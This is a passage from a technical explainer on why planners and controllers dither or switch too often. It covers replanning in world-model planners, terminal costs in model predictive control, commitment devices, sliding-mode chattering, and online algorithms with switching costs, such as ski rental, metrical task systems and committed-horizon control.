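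Deadline reset could still be the cause if CEM's objective scores only the final distance. Alternatively, each new random search may find a different way to push the object, so the planner dithers. Giving CEM an objective that rewards early arrival, without changing the search, would help separate the two explanations.

Comparisons like this can also mislead because replanning repeats the search. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that replanning raised success on Push-T from 12.5% to 36.1%, but a single plan given the same total amount of search succeeded in 48.6% of runs. So the gain from replanning came from the extra search, not the new observations. New observations did help in a second task, PointMaze, where replanning succeeded in 89.6% of runs, compared with 77.1% for a single plan that used far more search. But a shortage of search can't explain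 CEM's poor result in *LePlanner*, because replanning after every block gave it more search in total.

### Cures for a moving objective

The most direct fix is to keep the end date fixed and plan over one fewer step each time, so that a ten-step plan is followed by a nine-step plan, as in Bellman's recursion. Lattimore and Hutter confirm that a fixed end date makes planning time-consistent. However, the end date has to be known. For example, GC-IDM, one of the controllers that *LePlanner* discusses, works out each action from the number of steps remaining, so it cannot run without a time limit.

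A countdown also doesn't make a system act promptly. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes a task in which waiting always increases the reward, much as in the growing-reward case above. With a fixed end date, the best plan is to act at the last possible moment. The agent follows that plan consistently, but it has no time left if something goes wrong.

Control engineers often keep the moving horizon and add a terminal cost for everything beyond it. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, explains the standard conditions and credits a survey by Mayne and colleagues (2000) as probably the first to develop them systematically. The stage cost $\ell$ must be positive whenever the system is away from its goal, and each plan must end in a specified region around the goal. From any state $x$ in that region, some permitted input $u$ must keep the system inside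 it and satisfy

$$\Phi(f(x,u))\le \Phi(x)-\ell(x,u),$$

where $\Phi$ is the terminal cost and $f(x,u)$ is the next state. The terminal cost must therefore fall by at least as much as the step costs.

This condition rules out endless postponement. After executing one step, the planner can keep the rest of its old plan and add a suitable step at the end without raising the cost of what remains. The best new plan costs no more than that, so the planned cost falls at each replan by at least the cost of the step just executed. If the system stayed away from its goal, every step would have a positive cost and the planned cost would eventually fall below zero, which is impossible.

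For example, suppose a robot is three steps from a door and plans two steps ahead. Each step that starts away from the door costs 1, and the terminal cost is the number of steps still to go. (A two-step plan can't reach the door, so in this case the end region has to include the corridor.) Setting off at once costs 2 for the planned steps plus 1 for the remaining step, or 3. Waiting for one step and then setting off costs 4, so the robot sets off at once even though the door lies beyond its horizon.

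A terminal cost ensures progress only when paired with a stage cost that penalizes time spent away from the goal. Without that penalty, the inequality guarantees only that the planned cost will not rise, and the system can wait forever. *LePlanner*'s original objective was close to this case. The guarantee of progress also assumes an accurate model, and the plan can still change when it holds. Grüne shows that a long enough horizon can sometimes give the same guarantee without a terminal cost.

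*LePlanner*'s reward for early arrival needs no deadline at run time, because the controller learns from goals whose distance is known only during training. Training therefore requires recorded runs that show how soon a goal can be reached. The reward must also allow for detours. In Push-T the pusher often has to go round the object first, so the object may not move during the first two or three replans, and rewarding visible progress at every step would discourage the right plan. The evidence for this fix comes from four simulated tasks, and only the Push-T tests diagnosed the fault in detail.

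When changing the objective is impractical, people can bind themselves in advance. Strotz chose to receive his nine-month academic salary in twelve monthly payments, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. In Laibson's model, people hold savings that take one period to turn into cash, so they cannot spend them on impulse. The person in the earlier example could agree to forfeit a deposit if the task is still undone tomorrow evening. Tomorrow, doing the task will be worth $-1$ and putting it off for another day will seem to be worth 2 minus the deposit, so any deposit above 3 is enough.

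A law against building on the flood plain would bind people in a similar way. A longer commitment length does the same for a machine. Executing all five blocks raised the original *LePlanner* controller's success from 52% to 88% without retraining. Commitment reduces flexibility, though, and Strotz thought that people would bind themselves more often if they were less uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities.

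In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, a remedy that needs no outside constraint. A resolute person adopts the best plan at the outset and later carries it out because they resolved to, even if they would choose differently when starting afresh. They could decide today to do the task tomorrow, and then do it. That is worth 2 from today's point of view, whereas someone who reconsiders every morning gets nothing.

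Strotz had already stated the main objection, that it is not rational to follow a plan merely because it used to be the best one. When tomorrow comes, doing the task is worth $-1$ and skipping it is worth 0, and yesterday's resolution changes neither number. A defender of resolute choice can answer that people who keep their resolutions do better over time. If a similar task comes up every day, doing them all is worth $-1$ for today's task plus 2 for each later one, which is better than doing none if there is at least one more to come. But skipping only today's task and doing the rest would be better by 1, so this answer works only if one lapse makes later lapses more likely. A different defence, from Michael Bratman's account of intention, is based on people's limited time to deliberate.

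The designer of a machine has an easier problem, because the designer's aim can stay fixed while the controller's objective changes. If the two differ, the designer doesn't need to decide which is rational and can correct the objective or make the controller keep its plan for longer.

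## Stopping rapid switching in relay and sliding-mode control

A system can switch back and forth even when it has no plan to revise. A relay controller, the simplest kind of automatic controller, has two settings and chooses between them by comparing a measurement with a threshold. The thermostat that chatters around 20 °C works this way.

### A thermostat with a delay

Suppose a room warms at $r$ degrees per minute with the heating on and cools at the same rate with it off. To prevent chattering, an engineer gives the thermostat a switching band of $\pm h$. The heating comes on $h$ degrees below the target, goes off $h$ degrees above it, and otherwise keeps its last setting. *Relay Control*, an online tutorial, gives 0.5 to 1 °F as typical for home heating. In each cycle the temperature rises by $2h$ and falls by $2h$, so the period is $4h/r$.

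Now suppose the room responds only after a delay $T$, perhaps because the radiators take time to warm up and cool down. The temperature then goes $rT$ past the threshold on each side, and the period becomes

$$P=\frac{4h}{r}+4T.$$

With $r=0.5$, $h=0.5$ and no delay, the period is 4 minutes and the temperature swings half a degree each way. A one-minute delay with no band gives the same period and swing, so a delay alone is enough to sustain an oscillation. With both, the period is 8 minutes and the temperature swings a full degree each way. Widening the band therefore makes switching less frequent but the swings larger.

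This oscillation does not die away. Fridman, Fridman and Shustin, in *Steady Modes in Relay Systems with Delay*, analyse the equation

$$\dot x(t)=-\operatorname{sign}\,x(t-1),$$

where $\operatorname{sign}$ is $+1$ for positive numbers and $-1$ for negative ones. This is the thermostat without a band, with time measured in units of the delay. It has a stable oscillation with a period of 4. Faster oscillations with periods of 4/5, 4/9 and so on also satisfy the equation, but they are unstable, and almost every starting condition leads to the slow one.

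Delay also limits what a relay can control. Fridman and colleagues show that a relay can bound an error that would otherwise grow exponentially, provided that the delay is shorter than the error's doubling time and the error starts small enough.

Systems with inertia are less predictable. Illing, Ryan and Amann (2024), in *Dynamics of a time-delayed relay system*, found that a delayed relay loop with inertia can have many stable oscillations at the same settings. The starting conditions determine which one appears, so an engineer should test the loop from several of them. Sometimes the practical aim is only to make the oscillation acceptable. *Control of delay systems with relay* (2002), on fuel-air mixture control in engines, tunes the controller to set the amplitude and period of the slow oscillation.

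### Sliding-mode control

Fast switching has one great advantage, which is that it can cancel disturbances the controller can't measure. Sliding-mode control makes use of this. The designer first chooses a quantity $s$ that is zero when the system is behaving as it should. For a robot arm with position error $e$, this could be $s=\dot e+ce$, with $c$ positive. The states where $s=0$ form the sliding surface. While the arm stays on this surface, $\dot e=-ce$, so the error shrinks exponentially. The controller drives $s$ to zero with the law

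$$u=-k\operatorname{sign}(s).$$

Suppose that $\dot s=f+u$, where $f$ is an unknown disturbance whose size never exceeds $L$. If $k>L$, $s$ moves toward zero at a rate of at least $k-L$ and reaches it within a time $|s(0)|/(k-L)$. From then on, an ideal controller switches infinitely fast, and its average output exactly cancels $f$. The designer needs to know only $L$ to choose $k$.

Real actuators take time to respond. *The Bode Plots for Sliding-Mode Control Design* (Pérez-Ventura, 2025) simulated this controller with $k=5$, $L=1$ and $s$ starting at 1. With an ideal actuator, $s$ reached zero within the predicted 0.25 seconds and stayed very close to it. With an actuator time constant $\mu$ of 0.05 seconds, $s$ overshot because the actuator was still pushing in the old direction when $s$ crossed zero. It then oscillated about three times a second with an amplitude of 0.166, even though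 the simulation included no disturbance or noise.

A method called harmonic balance predicts this amplitude. It replaces the controller's square wave with its main sine component, which has amplitude $4k/\pi$. The oscillation sustains itself at the frequency where the actuator and the system together delay the wave by half a cycle. For this actuator that frequency is $1/\mu$ radians per second, and the wave shrinks there by a factor of $\mu/2$ on its way to $s$. The amplitude is therefore

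$$A=\frac{4k}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\mu}{2}=\frac{2k\mu}{\pi},$$

which gives 0.159, about 4% below the simulated value.

Chattering makes control less accurate, heats electrical circuits and wears out moving parts, according to *SMC in Power Converters and Drives* (2021). It can also excite fast vibrations that the designer left out of the model, which may damage the actuator or make the whole system unstable.

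Digital controllers add lag because they hold their output constant between samples. In *Robust Sliding Mode Control of a Magnetic Levitation System* (2021), the voltage swung over a range of 0.16 V at 0.625 Hz under one controller, and 0.0022 V at 25 Hz under another that sampled faster. The two controllers also use different feedback, so the sampling rate may not account for the whole difference. Hanan, Jbara and Levant (2023) developed a way to convert a sliding-mode law into discrete steps. Their method removes visible chattering in simulation while keeping the law's accuracy and resistance to disturbances.

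### Softer switching and smaller gains

A common remedy is a boundary layer, which replaces the jump at $s=0$ with a steep ramp. The law becomes

$$u=-k\operatorname{sat}(s/\Phi),$$

where $\operatorname{sat}(z)$ equals $z$ between $-1$ and $1$ and $\operatorname{sign}(z)$ outside that range. The ramp has slope $k/\Phi$, so a wider layer makes it gentler.

Engineers widely believed that the ramp eliminated chattering. *Analysis of Chattering in Sliding Mode Control Systems* (Boiko, 2011) showed that when the loop contains an unmodelled lag, this is true only if the ramp's slope is below a critical value. In one example the critical slope was 99.99. With a slope of 100.75, the system could oscillate about 16 times a second, and making the ramp almost five times steeper changed that frequency by less than 1%.

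Boiko warns that a gentle slope worsens performance. The ramp cancels a constant disturbance $f$ only when $s$ is $f\Phi/k$ away from zero, so a gentler ramp leaves a larger error. A relay with a slow actuator also rejects disturbances imperfectly. Pérez-Ventura calculates that a constant disturbance shifts the centre of the oscillation by about $f\mu$. For $f=1$ and the actuator above, this is 0.05, and the simulation gave 0.045.

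A ramp with slope $1/\mu=20$ would leave the same error of 0.05, so it would reject the disturbance about as well as the relay. After some initial ringing, it would not chatter, because its slope is below this actuator's critical slope of $2/\mu=40$. The critical slope is $2/\mu$ because the loop shrinks a wave to $\mu/2$ of its size at the frequency where the wave could sustain itself. The ramp would chatter only if the actuator's time constant exceeded 0.1 seconds, twice the assumed value.

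Lowering the gain $k$ also reduces chattering, since the amplitude is proportional to $k$. Pérez-Ventura estimates the greatest deviation from the surface by adding the shift caused by the disturbance to the amplitude of the chattering. For a constant disturbance of 1, the estimate is 0.21 with a gain of 5 and 0.13 with a gain of 2.4. The shift stays at about 0.05, so most of the difference comes from the chattering.

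However, the lower gain leaves less margin for disturbances. An ideal controller needs $k$ to exceed the disturbance only slightly, but with a slow actuator the simple formula for the shift requires $k$ to be at least 2.36 times the disturbance. Keeping that ratio for disturbances twice as large requires doubling the gain, which also doubles the chattering. The formula also assumes that the disturbance varies at less than a tenth of the chattering frequency.

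An adaptive controller can use a lower gain when the disturbance is below its worst case. In *Adaptive Super-Twist Control with Minimal Chattering Effect*, Utkin, Poznyak and Ordaz filter the control signal to obtain its average, which indicates how much control effort the disturbance currently requires. The controller then lowers its gain to the smallest value that still keeps the system on the sliding surface.

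Another way to lower the switching gain is to reduce the uncertainty that the switching must counter. *Comparison of Three Control Structures for Inducing Higher-Order Sliding Modes* (Wang, van Kampen and Chu, 2019) studied a controller that uses the latest measurements to calculate only the change in its command. Its switching has to counter only changes since the last sample and any error in the estimated effect of the controls. This remaining uncertainty was several orders of magnitude smaller than with a controller that relied on a full model of the system, and the controller chattered less.

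### Super-twisting and the dispute over continuous control

The super-twisting algorithm keeps the switching but moves it out of the control signal itself:

$$u=-k_1|s|^{1/2}\operatorname{sign}(s)+v,\qquad \dot v=-k_2\operatorname{sign}(s).$$

The square-root term shrinks as $s$ approaches zero, while $v$ builds up until it cancels the disturbance. Only the rate of change of $v$ jumps, so $u$ is continuous. To keep up with the disturbance, $k_2$ must exceed $\Delta$, the fastest rate at which the disturbance can change, whereas the relay's gain had to exceed the size of the disturbance.

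Super-twisting can chatter even though its control signal is continuous, because the square-root term becomes infinitely steep at $s=0$. Boiko and Fridman showed in 2005 that super-twisting with an actuator in the loop settles into a periodic motion. Vadim Utkin, a leading theorist of sliding-mode control, later gave examples in which the algorithm oscillated more than a plain relay.

Levant (2010), in *Chattering Analysis*, argued for higher-order controllers, the family that includes super-twisting. Levant classifies chattering by what happens as the lags and measurement errors shrink to zero, and one measure is the total distance the signal travels back and forth. With a relay, the amplitude shrinks in proportion to $\mu$ but the frequency rises in proportion to $1/\mu$, so the distance travelled per second stays the same however fast the actuator is. With super-twisting, the amplitude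 shrinks in proportion to $\mu^2$, so the distance shrinks to zero as $\mu$ does. Levant proves a similar result for a broad class of higher-order controllers and regards the remaining chattering as harmless.

Continuity alone can't explain this advantage. Levant describes simulations of an aircraft in which a linear controller's high gain made the horizontal stabilizer chatter, even though the controller's output had no jumps. The engineers later used a higher-order sliding-mode controller in the operational system. Levant, Livne and Lunz (2016) also say that the reduction in chattering does not come from the continuity of the control, and they obtain it by moving the jump to a higher derivative.

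Utkin's examples and Levant's theorem are compatible, as Pérez-Ventura and Fridman (2017), in *Is It Reasonable to Substitute Discontinuous SMC by Continuous HOSMC?*, showed. They set the relay's gain 10% above $L$ and chose super-twisting gains that minimize its amplitude. The predicted amplitudes are then

$$A_{\text{relay}}\approx0.70\,L\mu,\qquad A_{\text{super-twisting}}\approx5.60\,\Delta\mu^2.$$

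These are equal when

$$\mu^*=0.125\,\frac{L}{\Delta}.$$

Super-twisting oscillates less than the relay when the actuator's time constant is below $\mu^*$, and more when it is above. For a disturbance that varies as a sine wave, $\mu^*$ is about one-fiftieth of the wave's period. Levant's theorem applies as actuators become very fast, while Utkin's examples concern actuators that are slow compared with the disturbance.

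The table gives the amplitudes that Pérez-Ventura and Fridman found when they simulated one of Utkin's examples, with $L=\Delta=60$ and therefore $\mu^*=0.125$.

| Actuator time constant $\mu$ | Relay | Super-twisting |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 8.69 | 13.56 |
| 0.125 | 5.43 | 5.30 |
| 0.1 | 4.35 | 3.39 |

The formula is only a guide, because it leaves out the disturbance's effect on the error. With a sine-wave disturbance, super-twisting's error was already 25–29% smaller than the relay's at the predicted crossover. The crossover also depends on what the designer wants to limit. On a measure of the oscillation's average power, it is at $0.19L/\Delta$, so super-twisting remains the better choice with somewhat slower actuators.

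Pérez-Ventura's frequency-domain method can be used to assess the trade-offs of a related continuous controller, which switches the rate of change of $u$ according to the sign of $\dot s+bs$, where $b$ is a positive constant. With the same actuator, a gain of 5 and $b=1$, the error oscillated with an amplitude of 0.010, compared with 0.166 for the relay, and a constant disturbance left no lasting shift.

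The continuous controller removed most of the chattering but was no better than the relay at rejecting a moving disturbance. With a disturbance of size 1 that varied at 2 radians per second, the slow part of its error was 0.044, compared with 0.045 for the relay. It also needs a higher gain when disturbances change faster, and it has to calculate the derivative of the error, which amplifies measurement noise.

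### Fast planners acting through slow bodies

A planner can oscillate for the same reason as the thermostat. Suppose a dispatcher program sends one robot a minute to whichever of two charging stations has the shorter queue. The robots take two minutes to arrive, and both stations charge them at the same rate. When the first queue becomes longer, the dispatcher switches to the second station, but two robots are already on their way to the first. The difference between the queues therefore swings by about two robots each way and repeats about every eight minutes, which is four times the delay. Checking the queues ten times a second would not help, because the robots would still take two minutes to arrive.

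The dispatcher keeps switching even without noise, unlike the robot at the two corridors, because the robots' arrival at the chosen station makes the other station more attractive.

The frozen-snapshot test would not reveal the dispatcher's fault, because identical inputs always produce the same decision. An engineer can instead simulate the whole loop without noise and vary the delay. If the oscillation continues and its period grows with the delay, the loop itself is the cause.

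Requiring a margin before switching would make the dispatcher change its choice less often, but the queues would swing further, as the temperature did with a wider band. Counting the robots already on their way to each station as part of its queue would work better. The dispatcher would then send robots to the two stations alternately, and the queues would stay within about one robot of each other.

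## Weighing switching costs against better options

A system that finds a better option can seldom predict how long that option will stay better. If it switches at once, the advantage may disappear before it makes up for what was lost in switching, but waiting means continuing with the worse option. Computer scientists study such choices using online algorithms, which have to make each decision without information about what comes next.

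Researchers often judge an online algorithm by its competitive ratio, which is the worst-case ratio of its cost to the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. If the ratio is 2, the algorithm's cost is never more than twice that minimum. Some definitions also allow a fixed extra amount, which matters less the longer the task lasts.

### Renting or buying skis

Suppose renting skis costs 10 a day, buying a pair costs 100, and a skier doesn't know how many days they will ski. If they knew, they would rent if it was under 10 days and buy on the first day if it was over 10. Since they don't, they can only choose a day on which to buy if they are still skiing. The worst outcome is that the day they buy the skis is also their last day of skiing.

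| Day of purchase | Cost if skiing ends that day | Cost with hindsight | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 140 | 50 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 190 | 100 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 240 | 100 | 2.4 |

Buying on day 10 gives the lowest ratio. The skier pays 90 in rent for the first nine days and then 100 for the skis, so they never pay more than 190, when they would have paid 100 with hindsight. If they stop before day 10, they pay exactly what they would have paid with hindsight.

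The general rule is to switch once staying has lost about as much as switching would. If the robot from the first section finds a pallet loader blocking its aisle and a detour would add 30 seconds to its journey, it should wait 30 seconds, then take the detour if the aisle is still blocked. At worst it loses 60 seconds, when taking the detour immediately would have lost 30. If the aisle clears during the wait, the robot has lost no more time than it had to.

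Randomness can lower the ratio. A skier who tosses a coin to choose between buying on day 8 and buying on day 10 pays, on average, at most 1.8 times the lowest cost possible in hindsight. The best random rule lowers this to about 1.58 when the skis cost many days' rent. These figures assume that the length of the trip doesn't depend on the random choice. A random rule also makes a machine harder for people to predict.

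### Switching back and forth

The skier switches only once, but many systems can switch back. *An Optimal On-Line Algorithm for Metrical Task System* (Borodin, Linial and Saks, 1992) gives a general model of this. A metrical task system has $n$ states and a cost $d(i,j)$ for moving between states $i$ and $j$. The cost is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third state never costs less than moving directly. Tasks arrive one at a time, and the cost of each depends on the state in which the system carries it out.

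For example, a packing line might have one set-up for boxes and another for bags, with a changeover cost of 100. Some days' orders are cheaper to pack in one set-up and some in the other. A simple rule is to add up the extra cost of the current set-up since the last changeover and change over when the total reaches 100.

This rule never costs more than about four times as much as the best schedule chosen in hindsight. One full cycle, from boxes to bags and back, costs 400, made up of 100 in extra packing costs in each set-up and 100 for each changeover. Any other schedule costs at least 100 over the same period, because it either includes a changeover or stays in one set-up and incurs the 100 in extra packing costs that build up there.

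Borodin and colleagues also found the best possible rule. With two states, it waits after the first move until the extra cost reaches 200, the cost of switching and switching back, and its ratio is 3. So a system that can return to its old choice should wait somewhat longer than the skier before switching.

For $n$ states the best ratio is

$$2n-1,$$

so the guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. With ten set-ups, it is 19. The proof that no rule can do better imagines a "cruel taskmaster", who always sends a task that costs a little in the system's present state and nothing in any other. A deterministic system can't escape, because the taskmaster can work out where it will go next.

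Random choices help here too. If all moves cost the same, the system can stay in a state until that state's cost gets too high, then jump at random to a state whose cost is still acceptable. With ten states, its expected ratio is at most 5.9. For arbitrary moving costs, *Improved Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Parametrized Metrical Service Systems* (2026) reports that the known randomized ratio is of order $\log^2 n$.

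Few real environments behave like the cruel taskmaster. Borodin and colleagues call their own bound "unduly pessimistic" because it allows any sequence of tasks. They note that other researchers had already achieved a ratio of 2 for searching a list, where the possible tasks are much more restricted.

Good forecasts can improve on these ratios, but relying on them almost completely is risky. *The Price of Near-Perfect Consistency in Online Metric Matching with Predictions* (2026) considers algorithms that combine forecasts with a safe rule and whose cost is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of following the forecasts. For small $\varepsilon$, the guarantee against bad forecasts limits the algorithms' cost to about $e^{2/\varepsilon}$ times that of the safe rule, so halving $\varepsilon$ squares that factor.

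### Actions that vary continuously

Often the choice is a matter of degree, such as how many servers a data centre should keep running. In smoothed online convex optimization, the system chooses an action $x_t$ in each round $t$ and pays

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(f_t(x_t)+\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|\bigr).$$

The stage cost $f_t(x_t)$ measures how poorly the action suits the present round, and the second term is the switching cost, which grows with the distance moved. Convex means that the cost of the average of two actions is never more than the average of their costs. The system usually receives $f_t$ before it chooses $x_t$, but not the stage costs of later rounds.

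If the action is a single number, the best possible ratio is 2. If it consists of $d$ numbers, the ratio of any algorithm grows at least as fast as $\sqrt d$ unless the stage costs have special structure. *Smoothed Online Convex Optimization in High Dimensions via Online Balanced Descent* (Chen, Goel and Wierman, 2018) removed the dependence on $d$ for stage costs that rise steeply enough away from their minimum. Its algorithm moves towards lower stage cost only as far as it can while keeping switching and stage costs in balance, much as the skier balances rent against the price of skis.

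An even simpler method turns out to have a better guarantee. Suppose that the stage cost rises by at least $\kappa$ for each unit of distance from its minimum. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning*, show that a system which ignores switching costs and always moves to the current minimum has a ratio of

$$\max\left(1,\frac{2}{\kappa}\right).$$

At $\kappa\ge2$, this equals perfect hindsight, because staying even one round away from the minimum costs at least as much as moving there and back. The researchers published the formula as an upper bound in 2021. In October 2026 they added a proof that the method cannot beat this bound, and that for $\kappa\ge1$ no deterministic algorithm can. The best ratio for $\kappa<1$ is still unknown.

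With $\kappa=0.5$ the ratio is 4, and a simple case of dithering comes close to it. If the best action alternates between $-1$ and $1$, a system that starts at 0 and follows it for 100 rounds incurs 199 in switching costs, while one that stays at 0 incurs 50 in stage costs.

A system can account for switching costs in each round by choosing the action that minimizes $f_t(x)+\gamma\|x-x_{t-1}\|$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed weight. Zhang and colleagues prove that no value of $\gamma$ improves the ratio. If $\gamma$ is below $\kappa$, the system behaves exactly as if it ignored switching costs, and if $\gamma$ is above $\kappa$, the ratio is unbounded.

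Suppose that a system incurs a cost of 0.5 in every round it stays at 0, and that moving to 1 has a one-time cost of 1. With $\gamma=1$, which counts the move at its true cost, the system compares that cost with a saving of 0.5 in the present round and stays at 0. It makes the same comparison every round, so after 100 rounds it has incurred a total cost of 50 to avoid a single cost of 1. Under the ski-rental rule, the system would have moved after two rounds, at a total cost of 2, because the rule adds up the cost of staying over time. A planner with a longer horizon would also have moved, since it counts the savings from several rounds.

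A penalty works better when both kinds of cost grow with the square of the distance. Suppose that the stage cost rises by at least $\lambda/2$ times the squared distance from its minimum, and the switching cost is half the squared distance moved. Then ignoring switching costs gives a ratio of at most $1+4/\lambda$. If the stage cost is also convex, a suitable weight on the penalty reduces the bound to $1+2/\sqrt\lambda$. For a shallow stage cost with $\lambda=0.01$, the bounds are 401 and 21. A quadratic switching cost is very low for small moves, so the penalty makes the system move gradually instead of stopping it altogether.

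### Regret

An algorithm can have a low competitive ratio even when changing actions isn't worthwhile. Regret measures whether it is by comparing the algorithm's total cost with that of the best single action kept throughout. Researchers look for regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so that the average regret per round approaches zero. Standard methods achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ even with switching costs.

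In the alternating example, the system that follows the best action incurs at most 4 times the cost achievable with hindsight. But its regret is at least 149 after 100 rounds and grows by about 1.5 with each further round.

In general, no algorithm can guarantee both a constant competitive ratio and regret that grows more slowly than $T$. Chen, Agarwal and colleagues (2015) proved in *Online Convex Optimization Using Predictions* that this holds even with exact forecasts for a fixed number of rounds ahead, because in the worst case all the difficulty can lie just beyond the forecast rounds.

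Zhang and colleagues get both guarantees by assuming that stage costs are convex, that they rise at a rate of at least $\kappa$, and that actions stay within a region of diameter $D$. Their method averages the actions of two algorithms, one with a good competitive ratio and one with low regret, and gradually shifts the weight between them. If the two algorithms' costs in a round differ by $2D$ or more, it takes the lower-cost action. The total cost exceeds that of the first algorithm by at most $2D$, and that of the second by an amount of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

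They also compare their algorithms with a rival whose actions change over time. If the rival moves a total distance $P$, the low-regret algorithm alone has an extra cost of order $\sqrt{T(1+P)}$, and no algorithm can improve on that order in general.

### How far to commit to a forecast

Real systems usually have forecasts that are neither exact nor useless. Chen, Comden and colleagues, in *Using Predictions in Online Optimization* (2016), analysed how many steps of a plan a system should execute when its forecasts contain errors. They compare three methods, each of which plans $w$ steps ahead:

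- Receding-horizon control executes one step and then replans.
- Averaging fixed-horizon control runs $w$ copies of the planner, which start one step apart. Each copy follows its whole $w$-step plan before it plans again, and the system executes the average of their actions.
- Committed-horizon control runs $v$ copies, each of which follows $v$ steps of its plan before it plans again, and the system again executes the average.

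The other two methods are the extreme cases of committed-horizon control, $v=1$ and $v=w$. With $v=3$, one copy replans at steps 1, 4 and 7, another at steps 2, 5 and 8, and the third at steps 3, 6 and 9. Each copy continues from its own last action. At every step, one copy replans with fresh forecasts while the other two follow their existing plans.

Both extremes can fail badly. In one example, a data centre can run every job on a general-purpose server or use specialized servers, each slightly cheaper for one type of job but very expensive for another. The expensive type arrives just after the forecast window ends, so receding-horizon control chooses a specialized server. One step later, the expensive job enters the window and the controller switches to another specialized server. It switches at every step, even though its forecasts are perfect, because the general-purpose server always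 costs slightly more within the window.

In another example, forecasts cover ten steps but only the first few are correct. Receding-horizon control performs as well as a plan made with hindsight because it acts only on the correct part. If two steps are correct, averaging fixed-horizon control sends 80% of the work to the wrong servers. The wrong servers cost 6 per unit of work and the right ones cost 1, so its processing cost is five times as high.

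The main theorem limits the expected cost of committed-horizon control over $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb E[\text{cost}]\le \mathbb E[\text{hindsight cost}]+\frac{2T\beta D}{v}+\frac{2GT}{v}\sum_{k=0}^{v-1}\|f_k\|^{\alpha}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the switching cost per unit of distance and $D$ is the greatest distance between two permitted actions. A forecast error of size $z$ changes the stage cost by at most $Gz^\alpha$, and $\|f_k\|$ is the typical error of a forecast made $k+1$ steps ahead.

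The first added term is the loss from switching. Each copy replans once every $v$ steps and might then have to move across the full range of actions, so this term shrinks as $v$ grows. The second is the loss from acting on old forecasts. It averages over forecasts made 1 to $v$ steps ahead, so it grows with $v$ if distant forecasts are worse.

### Why the pattern of errors matters

If the errors are independent from one step to the next, the forecast for a given moment is equally good however early the system makes it. In Chen and colleagues' model, that forecast doesn't change before the moment arrives. Replanning brings no better information about the steps already planned, so the bound favours full commitment, $v=w$, even if the errors are large.

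With long-range correlation, each surprise affects everything that follows. If demand is higher than expected this hour, it will probably stay that way for the rest of the day. Errors therefore accumulate, and a new forecast corrects all the remaining steps at once. In the model, the typical error is $\|f_k\|=\sqrt{k+1}\,c\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the size of a single surprise and $c$ is the strength of its effect. A system that commits for a long time misses many of these corrections.

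Many forecasting methods, including the Kalman filter, fall between these cases because the effect of each surprise fades. If that effect shrinks by a factor $a$ at every step, the typical error rises at first and then levels off.

The table gives the sum of the two added terms per step, with $\alpha=1$, a switching term $\beta D=5$ and an error term $Gc\sigma=1$. The last column uses $a=0.9$.

| Commitment length $v$ | Independent errors | Long-range correlation | Fading correlation |
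|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 6.10 | 5.94 |
| 6 | 3.67 | 5.28 | 4.81 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 5.49 | 4.56 |
| 20 | 2.50 | 6.67 | 4.52 |

For long-range correlation, the calculation behind each entry is

$$\frac{10}{v}+\frac{2}{v}\left(\sqrt1+\sqrt2+\dots+\sqrt v\right).$$

With $v=1$ the total is $10+2=12$. With $v=6$ the switching part falls to 1.67 and the error part rises to 3.61, for a total of 5.28. This is the minimum, although $v=7$ gives almost the same total. With $v=20$ the switching part is only 0.5, but the error part is 6.17.

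Replacing the sum with an integral gives a simple approximation for the best commitment length under long-range correlation:

$$v^*\approx\left(\frac{3\beta D}{Gc\sigma}\right)^{2/3}.$$

In the example, the formula gives 6.1. Doubling the switching cost raises the result to 9.7, and doubling the forecast errors lowers it to 3.8. The formula applies only if the result lies between 1 and $w$.

These calculations minimize an upper bound on the extra cost, and the bound may be far above the actual extra cost. The chosen $v$ can also depend on how loose the bound is. For example, Chen and colleagues give a simplified bound for long-range correlation that is easier to analyse. With the numbers above, this simplified bound is smallest at $v=3$, although the system and its forecasts are the same. An engineer can use the bound to see which way to move $v$ when switching costs rise or forecasts get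 worse, but needs experiments on commitment length to choose its value.

The bound is probably loosest in its use of $D$, since few replans require a move across the whole range of actions. If the stage cost curves upwards at a rate of at least $m$, a second theorem replaces $D$ with $\beta/m$ in the switching term.

Averaging also works only when the average of the actions is itself a sensible action. A data centre can split its work between two groups of servers, but a robot that averages a left turn and a right turn may drive into the wall between two corridors. The same problem arises when robots average action chunks. The proof first limits the cost of each copy separately, so a robot that runs a single copy and executes $v$ steps of each plan has essentially the same guarantee without averaging.

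### Revising a plan gradually

Besides committing to part of a plan, a system can limit the influence of poor long-range forecasts by keeping its old plan and adjusting each planned action slightly whenever new forecasts arrive. Li, Qu and Li (2018), in *Online Optimization with Predictions and Switching Costs*, studied this method with exact forecasts, smooth and strongly convex stage costs, and a switching cost that grows with the square of the distance between consecutive actions. The method's extra cost over the best plan chosen in hindsight fell exponentially as the forecast window grew, at close to the fastest rate any algorithm can achieve.

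*Leveraging Predictions in Smoothed Online Convex Optimization via Gradient-based Algorithms* (Li and Li, 2020) extended the method to forecasts with errors. With a window of $W$ steps, the system adjusts each action $W$ times before executing it. The early adjustments use distant forecasts, and the last uses the latest forecast. Later adjustments partly undo earlier mistakes, so the bound weights the squared error of a forecast made $k$ steps ahead in proportion to $\rho^{k-1}$, where $\rho$ is less than 1.

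In simulations of a quadrotor following a moving target, this method outperformed both averaging fixed-horizon control and committed-horizon control, especially when forecast errors were large. However, its guarantee depends on smooth, strongly curved cost functions. A route planner choosing between two corridors doesn't have such a cost function, because a small adjustment can't turn one route into the other.

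### What worst-case analysis leaves out

Competitive ratios do not account for how likely each future is. Someone who skis for 30 days every winter should buy skis on the first day, even though buying immediately has a competitive ratio of 10. A robot with records of how long pallet loaders block an aisle can choose the waiting time with the lowest average delay. The ski-rental rule is most useful when such records are missing or no longer apply.

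The ratio also treats all costs as interchangeable. A robot heading for a person should not wait until the expected harm equals the switching cost before turning round, so safety limits have to override the rule.

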